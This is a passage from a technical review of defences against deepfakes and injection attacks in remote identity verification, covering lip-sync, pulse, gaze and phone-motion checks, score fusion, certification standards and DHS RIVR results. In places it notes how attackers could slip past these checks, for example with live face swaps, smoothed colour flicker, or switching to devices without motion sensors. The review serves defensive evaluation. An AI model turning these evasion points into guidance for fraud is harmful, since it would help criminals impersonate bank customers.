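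The better a generator such as *Avatar V* works, the more genuine its output should look to a motion verifier. No published test seems to have measured how far the accuracy of these verifiers would fall against *Avatar V* or a similar generator. Chapariniya and colleagues also did not study attackers who deliberately suppress or alter the movement cues, leaving that to future work.

An attacker with a recording of the victim may not need a new generator. He can use the recording to animate the victim's portrait, which produces the kind of video that avatar fingerprinting treats as genuine, or he can inject the recording itself. In both cases the movements are the victim's, so the service still needs a random prompt.

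### Known speakers and new customers

Motion checks suit people the verifier has already seen many times. A company has hours of its finance director on recorded calls, in different moods and meetings, and a fake call like the one in Hong Kong lasts long enough to collect many clips. A bank that regularly speaks to a client by video could build a similar reference. In both cases the verifier can respond to a suspicious score by calling back on a known number, so a false alarm does little harm.

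As with typing, the bank has no earlier behaviour to compare with when a customer first opens an account. If the customer sits silently for the selfie, the video contains little movement, and these methods were mostly trained on people talking. The bank could store the movements from the first session and check later ones against them, which might reveal that someone else has taken over the account. But if a fraudster opened the account with a face swap, the stored movements will be his own, and his later sessions will match them.

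The stored movements might still expose an attacker who opens several accounts. Avatar fingerprinting is designed to produce the same embedding for one driver whichever face he animates, so a bank could look for new customers who move like earlier ones. The published tests are easier, because both videos in each comparison show the same face. Searching a large customer base would also require a very low error rate. If the verifier wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, comparing one new customer with 10,000 earlier ones would produce about 100 false links.

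## Cross-checking face, voice, pulse, gaze and device motion

Cross-checking tests whether the signals in a session agree as they would for a live person. For example, the lips should move with the speech, and the picture should shift when the phone moves. The test needs no earlier recordings, so it can be used even in a new customer's first session.

### Adding up scores and testing agreement

A service can record several signals but score each one separately and then combine the scores, for example by averaging, without comparing the signals themselves. Suppose an attacker takes a genuine video of the victim speaking and replaces the sound with a genuine recording of the victim saying something else. Separate checks might give both the face and the voice a score of 0.95 for being real, so the average is also 0.95. Because both recordings are genuine, only comparing the lip movements with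 the sound can reveal the forgery.

Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, tested detection of this kind of forgery by training several versions of a detector on 20,000 real and 20,000 fake videos. One version condensed the sound and the lip movements into one summary each, then judged the two together. It caught about 6% of the videos with replaced sound. Another version aligned the sound and the lips frame by frame before judging them, and caught 92% to 94%.

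### Lip movement and speech

The most accurate version describes the sound and the lips at each moment with two lists of numbers, a and v, and passes four lists to the classifier:

a, v, a × v and |a − v|

The multiplication and subtraction work entry by entry. If the sound and the lips both give (1, 0), the product is (1, 0) and the difference is (0, 0). If the lips give (0, 1) instead, the product is (0, 0) and the difference is (1, 1). The products and differences give the classifier direct evidence of agreement and disagreement, but using them raised average accuracy only from 92.4% to 94.3%. Starting with networks already trained to recognise speakers raised it to 95.8%.

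The table shows the share of videos that two versions classified correctly, out of 320 of each kind.

| Video | Two separate summaries | Best frame-by-frame version |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Sound from another speaker | 5.9% | 95.6% |
| Other speech by the same speaker | 6.6% | 95.9% |
| Another speaker's sound, mouth redrawn to match | 83.4% | 95.0% |
| Same speaker's other speech, mouth redrawn to match | 82.2% | 93.4% |

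The redrawn mouths came from Wav2Lip, a generator that makes the lips follow a given soundtrack. The version with separate summaries caught most of these fakes, although it could hardly detect a mismatch between real lips and real speech. Much of the success against Wav2Lip may therefore come from detecting traces that Wav2Lip leaves in the picture. The best version caught 82.8% of 627 fakes made with Video-Retalking, a generator it hadn't been trained on.

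A face swap is harder to detect by comparing lips and voice, because both can belong to the attacker. For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 people in five languages and made about 380,000 fake clips with 11 video methods, including InSwapper and PersonaLive. Existing detectors did substantially worse when a fake kept authentic sound, which suggests that they relied heavily on mismatches between lips and speech. No language was consistently harder than the others.

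*SAVe* (2026) reports the same weakness. Its synchronisation check had an AUC of about 0.89 on Wav2Lip fakes, but only about 0.68 and 0.71 on fakes from two face-swap methods. Training on heavily compressed video lowered its AUC on the whole test collection from about 0.85 to 0.66.

Checking that lip movements match the speech would catch the attack that commercial voice checks missed, in which a synthetic voice played over unrelated lip movements. It wouldn't stop an attacker who uses a live face swap to look like the victim and reads the digits aloud himself. His voice wouldn't match the victim's, but a bank can't detect that without an earlier sample of the customer's voice.

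### Skin colour and pulse

Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, and with it the skin's colour. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) recovers a pulse from these changes in ordinary video. A standard method called CHROM averages the red, green and blue values of the face in each frame, then divides each colour by its average over the clip. It calculates

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

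pulse signal = X − αY

where α is the spread of X divided by the spread of Y. If a shadow makes all three colours 2% darker, X and Y both fall by 0.02 and, with α = 1, the changes cancel. Blood affects the three colours by different amounts, so some of its effect remains.

Developers first used pulse checks against false faces shown to a camera. A printed photo has no pulse and most masks hide the wearer's, but a good video replay can still show the pulse of the person filmed, according to *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras*. Later detectors relied on the idea that deepfakes, like printed photos, have no pulse.

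That idea fails for many face swaps, because they take their lighting and shading from the driving video. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, cites evidence from a 2025 experiment that swaps can inherit a valid pulse from the person in that video. Researchers measured people's heartbeats with electrodes while filming them, then made fakes from the videos. Heart rates recovered from the DeepFaceLive fakes had a median correlation of 0.89 with those of the driving videos.

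Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, measured how much of the pulse remains detectable in deepfake videos. They used recordings of 81 people wearing pulse sensors to make face swaps with FaceFusion and SimSwap. They also made reenactments, which they call motion transfer. The heart rate recovered from video differed from the sensor reading by an average of 3.1 beats a minute for real videos, 5.7 for face swaps and 12.5 for motion transfer.

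They then compared several ways of combining pulse features with facial behaviour, meaning expression, head position and gaze. The table gives the AUCs.

| Evidence | Face swap | Motion transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Facial behaviour only | 0.512 | 0.930 |
| Pulse features only | 0.893 | 0.953 |
| Weighted sum of both | 0.886 | 0.961 |
| Both sets joined together | 0.902 | 0.955 |
| Both sets compared over time | 0.928 | 0.968 |

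For face swaps, comparison over time did best, and the weighted sum did slightly worse than pulse features alone. But the AUC for comparison over time had a standard deviation of 0.057 across the five test groups, which is larger than its lead over the other methods. The training and test fakes also came from the same generators.

The 0.893 probably does not come mainly from damage to the pulse signal. Even with sensor readings for comparison, the best simple measure of that damage separated face swaps from real videos with an AUC of only 0.655. The learned pulse features did far better without a sensor, so they may contain other traces of the swap.

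### Detectors that work without a pulse

Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) found in *PulseGuard* that an established pulse detector's AUC fell from 0.999 on old face swaps to 0.576 on talking faces, which a generator animates from a single photo and a soundtrack. The drop is surprising because talking faces should be the easiest fakes for a pulse detector, since no real video supplies a pulse.

Harraq's later experiments help explain what such detectors measure. They compared CHROM with RhythmFormer, a more advanced pulse extractor, on short colour signals from Celeb-DF++ videos. The table gives the AUCs.

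| Signal | Talking faces | Reenactments | Face swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhythmFormer, face | 0.869 | 0.701 | 0.509 |
| CHROM, face | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| CHROM, background | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.720 |
| CHROM, face, heart-rate frequencies only | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.547 |
| CHROM, face, faster changes only | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.798 |
| CHROM, face, frames shuffled | 0.521 | 0.505 | 0.496 |

Colour changes in the background, which has no pulse, separated real videos from talking-face fakes as well as those in the face did. The most useful changes occurred 4 to 12 times a second, faster than a heartbeat. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes' colour signals let only 2.5% pass as real, while removing changes faster than 8 a second let 97% pass.

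Harraq attributes much of the signal to colour flicker that appears when a generator animates a still picture. To test this, the study used real videos to animate their own first frames. One generator's output could be told apart from the real videos with an AUC of up to 0.931. When the same generator rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUC was only 0.582. These tests had only 32 to 34 clips in each class, and part of the flicker in the original fakes may come from how their makers saved them.

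The detectors had also learned where the real videos came from. After training on Celeb-DF++, the CHROM face detector labelled at least 99% of real FaceForensics++ videos as fake. A bank could see the same failure with customers whose phones differ from those in the training data. Adding pulse and lip features to a general image detector did not improve its AUC, which was 0.957 without them and 0.938 with them.

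Smoothing the flicker might be an easy way to fool such a detector, although the filtering experiment altered extracted colour signals, not finished videos. A check that measured the pulse more accurately would still have trouble with live face swaps, because if the service compared the pulse in the face video with a finger sensor's reading, both could show the attacker's heartbeat.

### Gaze and what is on the caller's screen

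Video-call software can determine what the other person's screen displays. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) used this information in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* to check whether a caller's eyes move as they should during a conversation. They recorded 47 volunteers talking to a member of the research team, then made fakes of the recordings with DeepFaceLive and FaceShifter.

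Their software estimated where on the screen the volunteer was looking and measured the direction and distance from that point to six places on the other person's face. It also recorded who was speaking. People look away more while speaking than while listening, so a glance away that is normal for a speaker can be odd for a listener.

With about a minute of video, the detector was 82% accurate on both types of fake together, 99% on FaceShifter alone and 73% on DeepFaceLive alone. The combined data seem to include two fakes for every real recording, in which case always answering "fake" would be about 67% accurate. Combining ten overlapping windows raised accuracy on DeepFaceLive by about 2.4 percentage points, but took nearly another minute.

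The detector may respond to badly drawn eyes more than to unnatural conversation. The fakes copied the gaze of a real person in a real conversation. One gaze tracker the researchers tried needed calibration, and calibrating it removed the difference between real and fake gaze. This suggests that the generator distorted gaze in a fairly regular way, which a better generator could avoid.

The method suits long calls better than a selfie check. The gaze estimates were off by 42 millimetres on average, more than half the width of many phone screens. Slight glare on glasses made the estimates very inaccurate. Kohler and colleagues also warn that the detector could mistake people for deepfakes if they have a squint or social differences that affect their gaze.

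### Phone motion in CanSelfie

People move a phone in a recognisable way when they take a selfie. They tilt it upright, hold it fairly still for about a second after the picture, then tip it back. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* introduced CanSelfie, a dataset of these movements published in May 2026. It contains 375 genuine recordings from 30 people using a commercial verification app. The phone's motion sensors took 50 readings a second. Everyone sat down, used the same phone model (a Huawei Honor 200) and recorded all their selfies in one session.

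The researchers didn't carry out real injection attacks. They used three substitutes, which they call attack proxies:

- In six stationary recordings, the phone lay on a table or in a mount and filmed a face on another screen.
- In 11 handheld recordings, one of two people held the phone and filmed another screen.
- In 18 delayed recordings, the motion was genuine, but the researchers moved the recorded time of the selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds.

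The detectors learned only from genuine recordings, and they flagged movements that differed too much from those recordings. The table shows two of the best detectors, using only the accelerometer.

| Result | QUANT with 3 nearest neighbours | ROCKAD |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings rejected | 2.37% | 0% |
| Stationary proxies accepted | 0% | 0% |
| Handheld proxies accepted | 18.2% | 63.6% |
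| Delayed proxies accepted | 77.8% | 67.8% |
| Average of the three proxy rates | 32.0% | 43.8% |

The averages give each type of proxy equal weight. Across all 35 proxy recordings, QUANT accepted 16, or 46%. The samples are also very small. QUANT accepted two of the 11 handheld recordings, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%, and none of the six stationary ones, which is compatible with a rate of up to 46%.

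The delayed proxies come closest to testing agreement, because their motion is normal and only its timing is wrong. They were the hardest to detect. The 32.0% average therefore depends heavily on how common motionless phones are among real attacks. An attacker who injects video while holding the phone normally could produce genuine motion at the right time, and one who controls the software could supply false sensor data. The paper excludes both attacks from its tests. It also analyses motion alone, without video or a face matcher.

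### Recognising the person from the motion

The same recordings helped to identify people. The best classifier used nine sensor channels and had an EER of 1.07%. At a threshold set in advance for a false rejection rate of about 1%, it rejected 1.40% of genuine attempts and accepted 7.01% of impostors. Another classifier had an EER of 9.85% but accepted every impostor at its preset threshold, so the EER was a poor guide to how it would perform in use.

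The 1.07% figure comes from a favourable case, because the classifier had trained on all 30 people, including those who later served as impostors, and each person's samples came from one sitting. A bank has to reject strangers it has never recorded. When the researchers trained a separate model for each user, using only that person's ten selfies, the version with the lowest false rejection rate (0%) accepted 79.9% of impostors. None of the tests shows whether the service could recognise a customer on another day or on a new phone.

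### Comparing the motion with the picture

A more direct cross-check compares the phone's movement with what the camera films. If the phone moves left, a still face should shift right in the image, and nearby features should shift more than distant ones. *A-Live* describes a 2015 method that has the user move the phone, then compares the phone's motion readings with the face's movement in the video.

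A prerecorded video would fail such a test unless its movement happened to match the phone's. But an attacker can build a three-dimensional model of the victim and render it from the phone's current position, so that the picture matches the phone's motion. Zhou and colleagues cite such an attack, which used virtual reality and a face reconstructed from photos to get past a phone-motion check.

### Muscle movements in A-Live

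A hand holding a phone is never completely still. A-Live, from the company Aerendir Mobile, uses the accelerometer and gyroscope to look for tiny movements caused by the muscles. It treats the sensor readings as

X(t) = M(t) + N(t) + E(t)

where M is deliberate movement, N is muscle activity and E is noise. The three overlap too much for a simple filter to separate them. A-Live instead calculates about 50 features from one second of readings, such as their irregularity and how their energy spreads across frequencies. About 100 small decision trees then classify them as human or not.

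The tests of A-Live used remote testing services to run automated scripts on real devices, across 61 Android models and 40 Apple models. A-Live wrongly accepted nine of the 61,000 scripted trials on Android and none of the 40,000 on Apple devices. It rejected 13 of 3,000 genuine trials on Android and eight of 2,500 on Apple devices. Phones in a testing centre normally sit still, so a much simpler motion check might also reject most of these attacks.

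The researchers also ran a harder test, in which a motorised mount shook the phone in many different patterns. A-Live rejected every attack, but the paper doesn't say how many there were. It also reports no test with recorded human movement, either replayed by a machine or injected into the app. The tests therefore support A-Live only as a defence against unattended phones and motorised movement. A live face-swap attacker could pass A-Live's check by holding the phone himself, because it would correctly detect a human hand.

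### What a second check adds

Suppose each of two checks passes 10% of attacks, and an attacker has to get past both. The share that succeeds is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is 0.1 and r is the correlation between the two results.

| How the errors are related | Attacks that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| Independent, r = 0 | 1% |
| Partly shared, r = 0.5 | 5.5% |
| One forgery defeats both, r = 1 | 10% |

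The last case is easy to produce. Suppose 90 of every 100 attackers use crude replays that fail both checks, and the other 10 use live face swaps that pass both. Each check alone passes 10% of attackers, and so does the combination. The second check stops no additional attackers, even though it stops 90% when tested alone.

It still costs some honest customers their access. If one check rejects 2% of genuine users and the other 3%, and their errors are independent, requiring both rejects

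1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.94%

Among 99,000 genuine sessions, that means about 4,890 rejections, compared with 1,980 for the better check alone. Running both checks on the same attacks is the only way for a developer to find out whether the extra 2,910 rejections bring any added protection.

The signals that survive a live face swap are likely to agree closely, because the attacker really is speaking, has a heartbeat and is holding a phone. Cross-checks are better suited to detecting spliced sound, unattended devices and animated photos. Someone who has recorded a victim's entire session could also replay the video, sound and motion together. These would agree because they came from one real event, so the service would still need a random challenge.

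### When one score hides another

Depending on the rule for combining scores, a system can accept a forgery that fails one of its checks. For example, a forged face might score 0.98 and its motion 0.30, when each check normally requires 0.50.

| Rule | Result | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.64 | 0.50 | Accept |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.25 | Accept |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.50 | Accept |
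| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 | Reject |

The minimum rule requires both checks to pass, so it would also reject a genuine customer with a face score of 0.90 and a noisy motion score of 0.45, whom the average would accept. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (2019) describes an experiment that combined heartbeat recognition with a fingerprint spoof detector using a weighted sum, a product and a maximum. It also calls for methods that account for some traits being easier to forge than others.

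A likelihood ratio can do this by dividing the probability of a score from a genuine user by its probability from an impostor. Suppose 30% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors reach a certain face score, giving a ratio of 300, and a poor motion score has a ratio of 0.05. If the scores are independent, the combined ratio is 15, which favours acceptance. Now suppose that one impostor in ten uses a face swap, and that swaps reach the same face score as often as genuine users do. A good face match is then weaker evidence of identity, so the face ratio falls to about 9.7 and the combined ratio to 0.49, and the same scores favour rejection.

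Rodrigues and colleagues proposed two fusion methods, one based on likelihood ratios and the other on fuzzy logic, that account for how secure each biometric is. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), both resisted spoofing better than traditional fusion.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) tested the common belief that an attacker must forge every trait to defeat a combined system. It simulated attacks on a face and fingerprint system by replacing an impostor's score for one trait with a genuine user's score. This assumes a perfect forgery of that trait, which makes it a useful stress test but a poor estimate of how often a real forgery would work. It also leaves the other score unchanged, so it can't represent a face swap that affects several signals together. There seem to be no published tests of live face swaps against a complete service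 that combines face matching with speech, pulse and phone motion.

### Missing and noisy signals

Many sessions lack one of the signals. A silent selfie has no speech to compare with the lips, and most desktop computers have no motion sensors. Poor light, movement and a cheap camera can spoil a pulse reading.

If a system ignores missing signals, an attacker can avoid the motion check by switching to a laptop, just as he can use a browser fallback to avoid attestation. If it gives less weight to noisy signals, he can blur the picture or add background noise to weaken the check that would expose him. Treating every missing signal as a failure prevents the laptop switch, but if 10% of honest customers can't supply a signal, that 10% will be rejected too.

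The decision rule proposed with CanSelfie is less severe. Poor motion can count towards rejection or lead to an additional check, but good motion can't make up for a failed face match. A missing reading could lead to the same additional check, which would have to be at least as hard to spoof as the one it replaces.

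## What laboratory tests and certificates show

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who tested their own attacks or defences. A bank buying an identity check usually sees a certificate or press release about how the product did at an outside laboratory. The value of either document depends mainly on which attacks the laboratory tried and how many times.

### Test methods and requirements

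| Document | Origin | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | International standard, current edition 2023 | How to test liveness detection against false samples shown to a sensor |
| CEN/TS 18099 | European technical specification, November 2024 | How to test defences against injected samples |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | European technical specification | What a service must do when it checks identities, in person or remotely |
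| NIST SP 800-63-4 | United States guidelines | What a service must do to establish and verify digital identities |

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to measure and report attack-detection performance, and classifies known attack types. It does not cover the security of the whole system and sets no pass mark. A claim that a product was "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" therefore means little without details of the attacks the laboratory used and the error rates it allowed.

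iProov (2026), a vendor whose product has been tested under CEN/TS 18099, describes a two-stage evaluation. Evaluators first try to get an attack method working, such as an emulator or altered network traffic. If one works, they use it to deliver attack instruments (deepfakes or other false samples). A product can therefore do well either by blocking the attack method or by recognising the false sample.

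The specification excludes presentation attacks, so a product also needs a separate test for those. It also excludes the strength of cryptographic mechanisms, such as the protected chips that can hold attestation keys, so a good result is no evidence that an attacker can't extract those keys.

The other two documents, ETSI's specification and the NIST guidelines, place duties on services. ETSI's specification requires injection testing and documented evidence, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The specification covers face-to-face checks, remote checks with a member of staff, and unattended remote checks. iProov reads the NIST guidelines as requiring organisations to prove that they resist both presentation attacks and injected deepfakes, but it sells such protection and so has an interest in a strict reading.

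ISO/IEC 25456, an international counterpart to CEN/TS 18099, was still in development in July 2026. ISO's members approved the project in a vote that closed in December 2024, and experts from the security and biometrics committees share the work, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. ISO/IEC lists the document as a working draft, several stages short of publication. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics expect it to weight attacks by complexity, and they are discussing a minimum list of attack methods. A shared list would make results from different laboratories easier to compare, but vendors could build their defences around it while attackers use other methods. The same experts don't expect cameras that attest to their own firmware to become mandatory soon.

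ISO/IEC has registered a separate project on testing deepfake detection in biometric systems. It too leaves out the security of the whole system.

### Eighteen products in one test

A test that puts many products through the same attacks is more useful to a buyer than a single vendor's certificate. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran such a test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025. The liveness results came out in March 2026.

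According to Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, the test involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A consisted of easy attacks such as printouts and screen replays, class B of masks and cut-out photos, and class C of attacks that need special hardware or more money. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

The Rally classed six of the 18 systems as active, meaning that volunteers went through the whole capture process with them, and 12 as passive, meaning that they analysed samples recorded earlier. Active systems in this sense don't necessarily ask the user to perform gestures. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) describes the company's entry in the active group as needing none. The results therefore can't show whether asking customers to act makes a check safer.

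DHS published the results under code names, and some vendors then revealed which system was theirs. The table combines their announcements with figures from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| System | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P9, Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds to process a sample |
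| A5, Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds for the whole transaction |
| A2, Identy.io, active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, about 6% on Apple phones | Within the 20-second goal for the whole transaction |

P9 and A5 were the only systems to meet every threshold. A2 stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% limit for rejecting genuine users by one percentage point, because of its result on Apple phones.

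Eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for wrongly rejecting genuine users (BPCER), but only P9 met the threshold for wrongly accepting attacks (APCER). Paravision puts the next-best passive system's error at eight times its own, which would be about 14%. Three active systems met the APCER threshold and two met the BPCER threshold, but only A5 met both.

Paravision's own result supports its conclusion that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option, but only for one product. The results for the other 11 passive systems suggest the opposite. The company also says its system is about ten times faster than the best active one, but it compares the time its software takes to analyse a finished sample with the time a person takes to complete the whole check.

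A bank choosing between P9 and A2 has to weigh the harm from missed attacks against the harm from rejecting honest customers. In 100,000 sessions with 1,000 attacks like those in the Rally, P9 would miss 17 attacks and reject fewer than 495 honest customers. A2 would miss none but reject about 3,400 customers if they all used Android phones, or 5,900 if they all used Apple phones. The bank could send most of the rejected customers to a second check.

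Most of the vendors that identified themselves had results worth advertising. Aware's results were mixed. Its active system stopped all attacks in classes A and B, and its passive system stopped all those in class C, the hardest class, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The passive system still missed the overall threshold, so it must have let through too many of the easier attacks. Buyers therefore can't assume that a system that stops the hardest attacks will also stop easier ones.

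The attacks used photographs, displays and face masks, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. None replaced the camera's data, so even A2's perfect score doesn't show how A2 would handle a live face swap fed through a virtual camera. Identy.io itself calls injection the fast-growing threat.

### The earlier demonstration

DHS had completed a similar test, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, in 2024. The table compares liveness results from the two tests. Figures for the earlier test come from Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

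| | Demonstration, 2024 | Rally, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 6 active, 15 passive | 6 active, 12 passive |
| Volunteers | 661 | 645 |
| Stopped every attack | 2 active, 2 passive | 1 active |
| Active systems within the BPCER limit | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Passive systems within the BPCER limit | 9 of 15 | 8 of 12 |

The BPCER limit was 3% in the first test and 5% in the second, and different companies entered, so the comparison doesn't show that products got worse at stopping attacks or better at accepting genuine users. The attack classes may differ too. Facephi, which took part in the first test, lists video playback on a screen under class B, whereas Paravision lists screen replays under class A.

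Idemia's active system caught every attack in the 2024 test but let through 3.3% in the 2025 test. The attacks may have become harder, or the product may have changed.

In the earlier test, one commercial system missed 88% of printouts and screen attacks, although the median was 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Active systems rejected between 6% and 59% of genuine users. Their error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over. These are among the few public figures on age, but they don't show whether older people had trouble with the gestures, the instructions or something else.

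The demonstration also tested face matching. Most of the matchers rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time, but impostors from the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often. A thief can choose a stolen document that roughly matches him, so a false acceptance rate measured on random pairs understates the risk even without deepfakes.

In September, Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026) reported that DHS was extending the Rally to deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. In October, Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026) gave the benchmarks for the second round, which include deepfake detection and use harder data. DHS plans to make the tests recurring and to name the vendors in the third round. Naming them would help buyers more than any change to the attacks, because companies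 with poor results could no longer keep them private.

### Two injection tests in which nothing got through

iProov submitted its Dynamic Liveness product to Ingenium Biometric Laboratories in Britain. The 40-day evaluation followed Ingenium's own Level 4, which iProov describes as stricter than the highest level in CEN/TS 18099. It covered at least three injection methods and 15 attack instruments. The laboratory couldn't get any of the methods to work, so it never delivered the 15 instruments.

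This is good evidence that the product is hard to inject into, but it does not show whether the product would detect a deepfake, because none ever reached its detector. If someone later found a fourth method that worked, the bank would be relying on that untested detector. The BPCER, the share of genuine customers wrongly rejected, was 1.3%. The standard's limit is much looser, at 15%, so a product could pass while rejecting about one genuine customer in seven.

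iProov published the result itself and offers the laboratory's report on request. The second result concerns Idemia, whose injection defences blocked every attack in an evaluation by another laboratory, BixeLab, as Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported in October. "All attacks blocked" is a fraction without its denominator. A buyer should ask how many methods the laboratory tried, how many attempts it made with each, and whether any fake reached the detector.

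### How much a score of zero proves

Suppose a system lets through a share p of attacks of a certain kind. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

If all 600 attempts in a test fail, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 0.5%. At any higher rate, the laboratory would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no successes.

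| Independent attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only if the attempts are independent, and laboratory attempts rarely are. A laboratory might make six masks and present each one 100 times. If a mask that fails once tends to keep failing, the later presentations add little. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

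1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of attempts per mask and r is the correlation between results from the same mask. With m = 100 and r = 0.2, the 600 attempts are worth about 29 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.5% to about 10%. If the mask alone decides the result, they are worth six, and the limit is 39%.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory drew its attacks at random from those the system will face, which no laboratory can do. The limit therefore applies only to the kinds of attack tested, not to a face-swap program released after the test or an adaptive attack the laboratory did not try to build.

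For this reason, the formula doesn't suit the iProov result. Experts chose the three injection methods, so they aren't a random sample, and the 63% in the table isn't a sensible estimate of the risk. The evaluation is closer to a penetration test, in which skilled people look for a way in for a limited time. This team found none in 40 days. That result is useful, but it can't be turned into a percentage, and a criminal group that sells injection tools can spend longer.

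Selective publication makes scores of zero look even better. If 20 systems each let through 3% of attacks and a laboratory made 100 attempts on each, each system would have about a 4.8% chance of letting none through. On average, one of the 20 would score zero by luck, and its maker would have the most reason to publicise the result. The Rally is less open to this problem than private certificates because DHS published all 18 results, though the best of the 18 will still tend to look somewhat better than it is.

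Rejection rates depend on the test too. Identy.io reports that its technology earlier scored 0% for both APCER and BPCER in tests by iBeta, a laboratory that certifies liveness products. In the Rally, where 645 volunteers of varied backgrounds used the product themselves, the company's system rejected between 3% and 6% of genuine users. The Rally is probably closer to what a bank's customers would experience.

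### The missing test for forged behaviour

A bank has much less evidence about how well a typing or swiping check resists forgery. The general frameworks don't exclude such checks. CEN/TS 18099 applies to other biometrics as well as faces, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, and the planned international standard covers systems that use one or several kinds of biometric. ISO/IEC's *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025) applies to biometric systems in general. But these documents don't appear to specify how a laboratory should forge someone's typing, and there seems to be no public comparison like the Rally for behavioural products.

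A fair test could adapt the two stages of CEN/TS 18099. The laboratory would first try to get false touch, typing or motion data into the app, as WhiteLie did with sensor readings. It would then deliver forged behaviour through any route that worked. If no route worked, it should still feed the forgeries directly to the model, so that the certificate covers both the app's resistance to false data and the model's resistance to forged behaviour. Human imitators and robots would need separate tests on a real device.

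The forgeries should include replays, samples built from population averages, output from generators, and searches for any input the model accepts. Each type needs its own error rate, for the same reason that ISO/IEC calls for APCER to be reported by attack type. At least one generator should be new to the vendor, because detectors trained on some generators often fail on others. The report should also state whether the forger had no sample of the victim, a few minutes of typing, or a long recording together with the system's accept and reject decisions.

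In a spoofing test, the number of accounts attacked matters more than the number of forgeries. An average acceptance rate of 5% could mean that every account accepts one forgery in 20, or that one account in 20 accepts them all, which is much worse for the owners of those accounts. Sending 10,000 forgeries to 30 accounts can't reliably distinguish a safe system from one that leaves 5% of its users exposed, because there is a 21% chance that none of those users would be among the 30. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accounts are exposed to a given forgery, a laboratory would need to try it on 299 randomly chosen accounts and have every one reject it. Most of the touch, gait and mouse studies described earlier had far fewer participants.

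A test of behavioural verification would have to bring genuine users back after weeks or months, and on more than one device, because their behaviour drifts and a model can look secure by rejecting everyone who has changed. The vendor should fix its threshold before the test begins. For a check that runs throughout a session, the laboratory should also measure how long an intruder can act before being locked out, since a system that takes ten minutes to detect a forger may have a good error rate but still be too late to stop a payment. It should also measure how often the system locks out the owner in an ordinary week.
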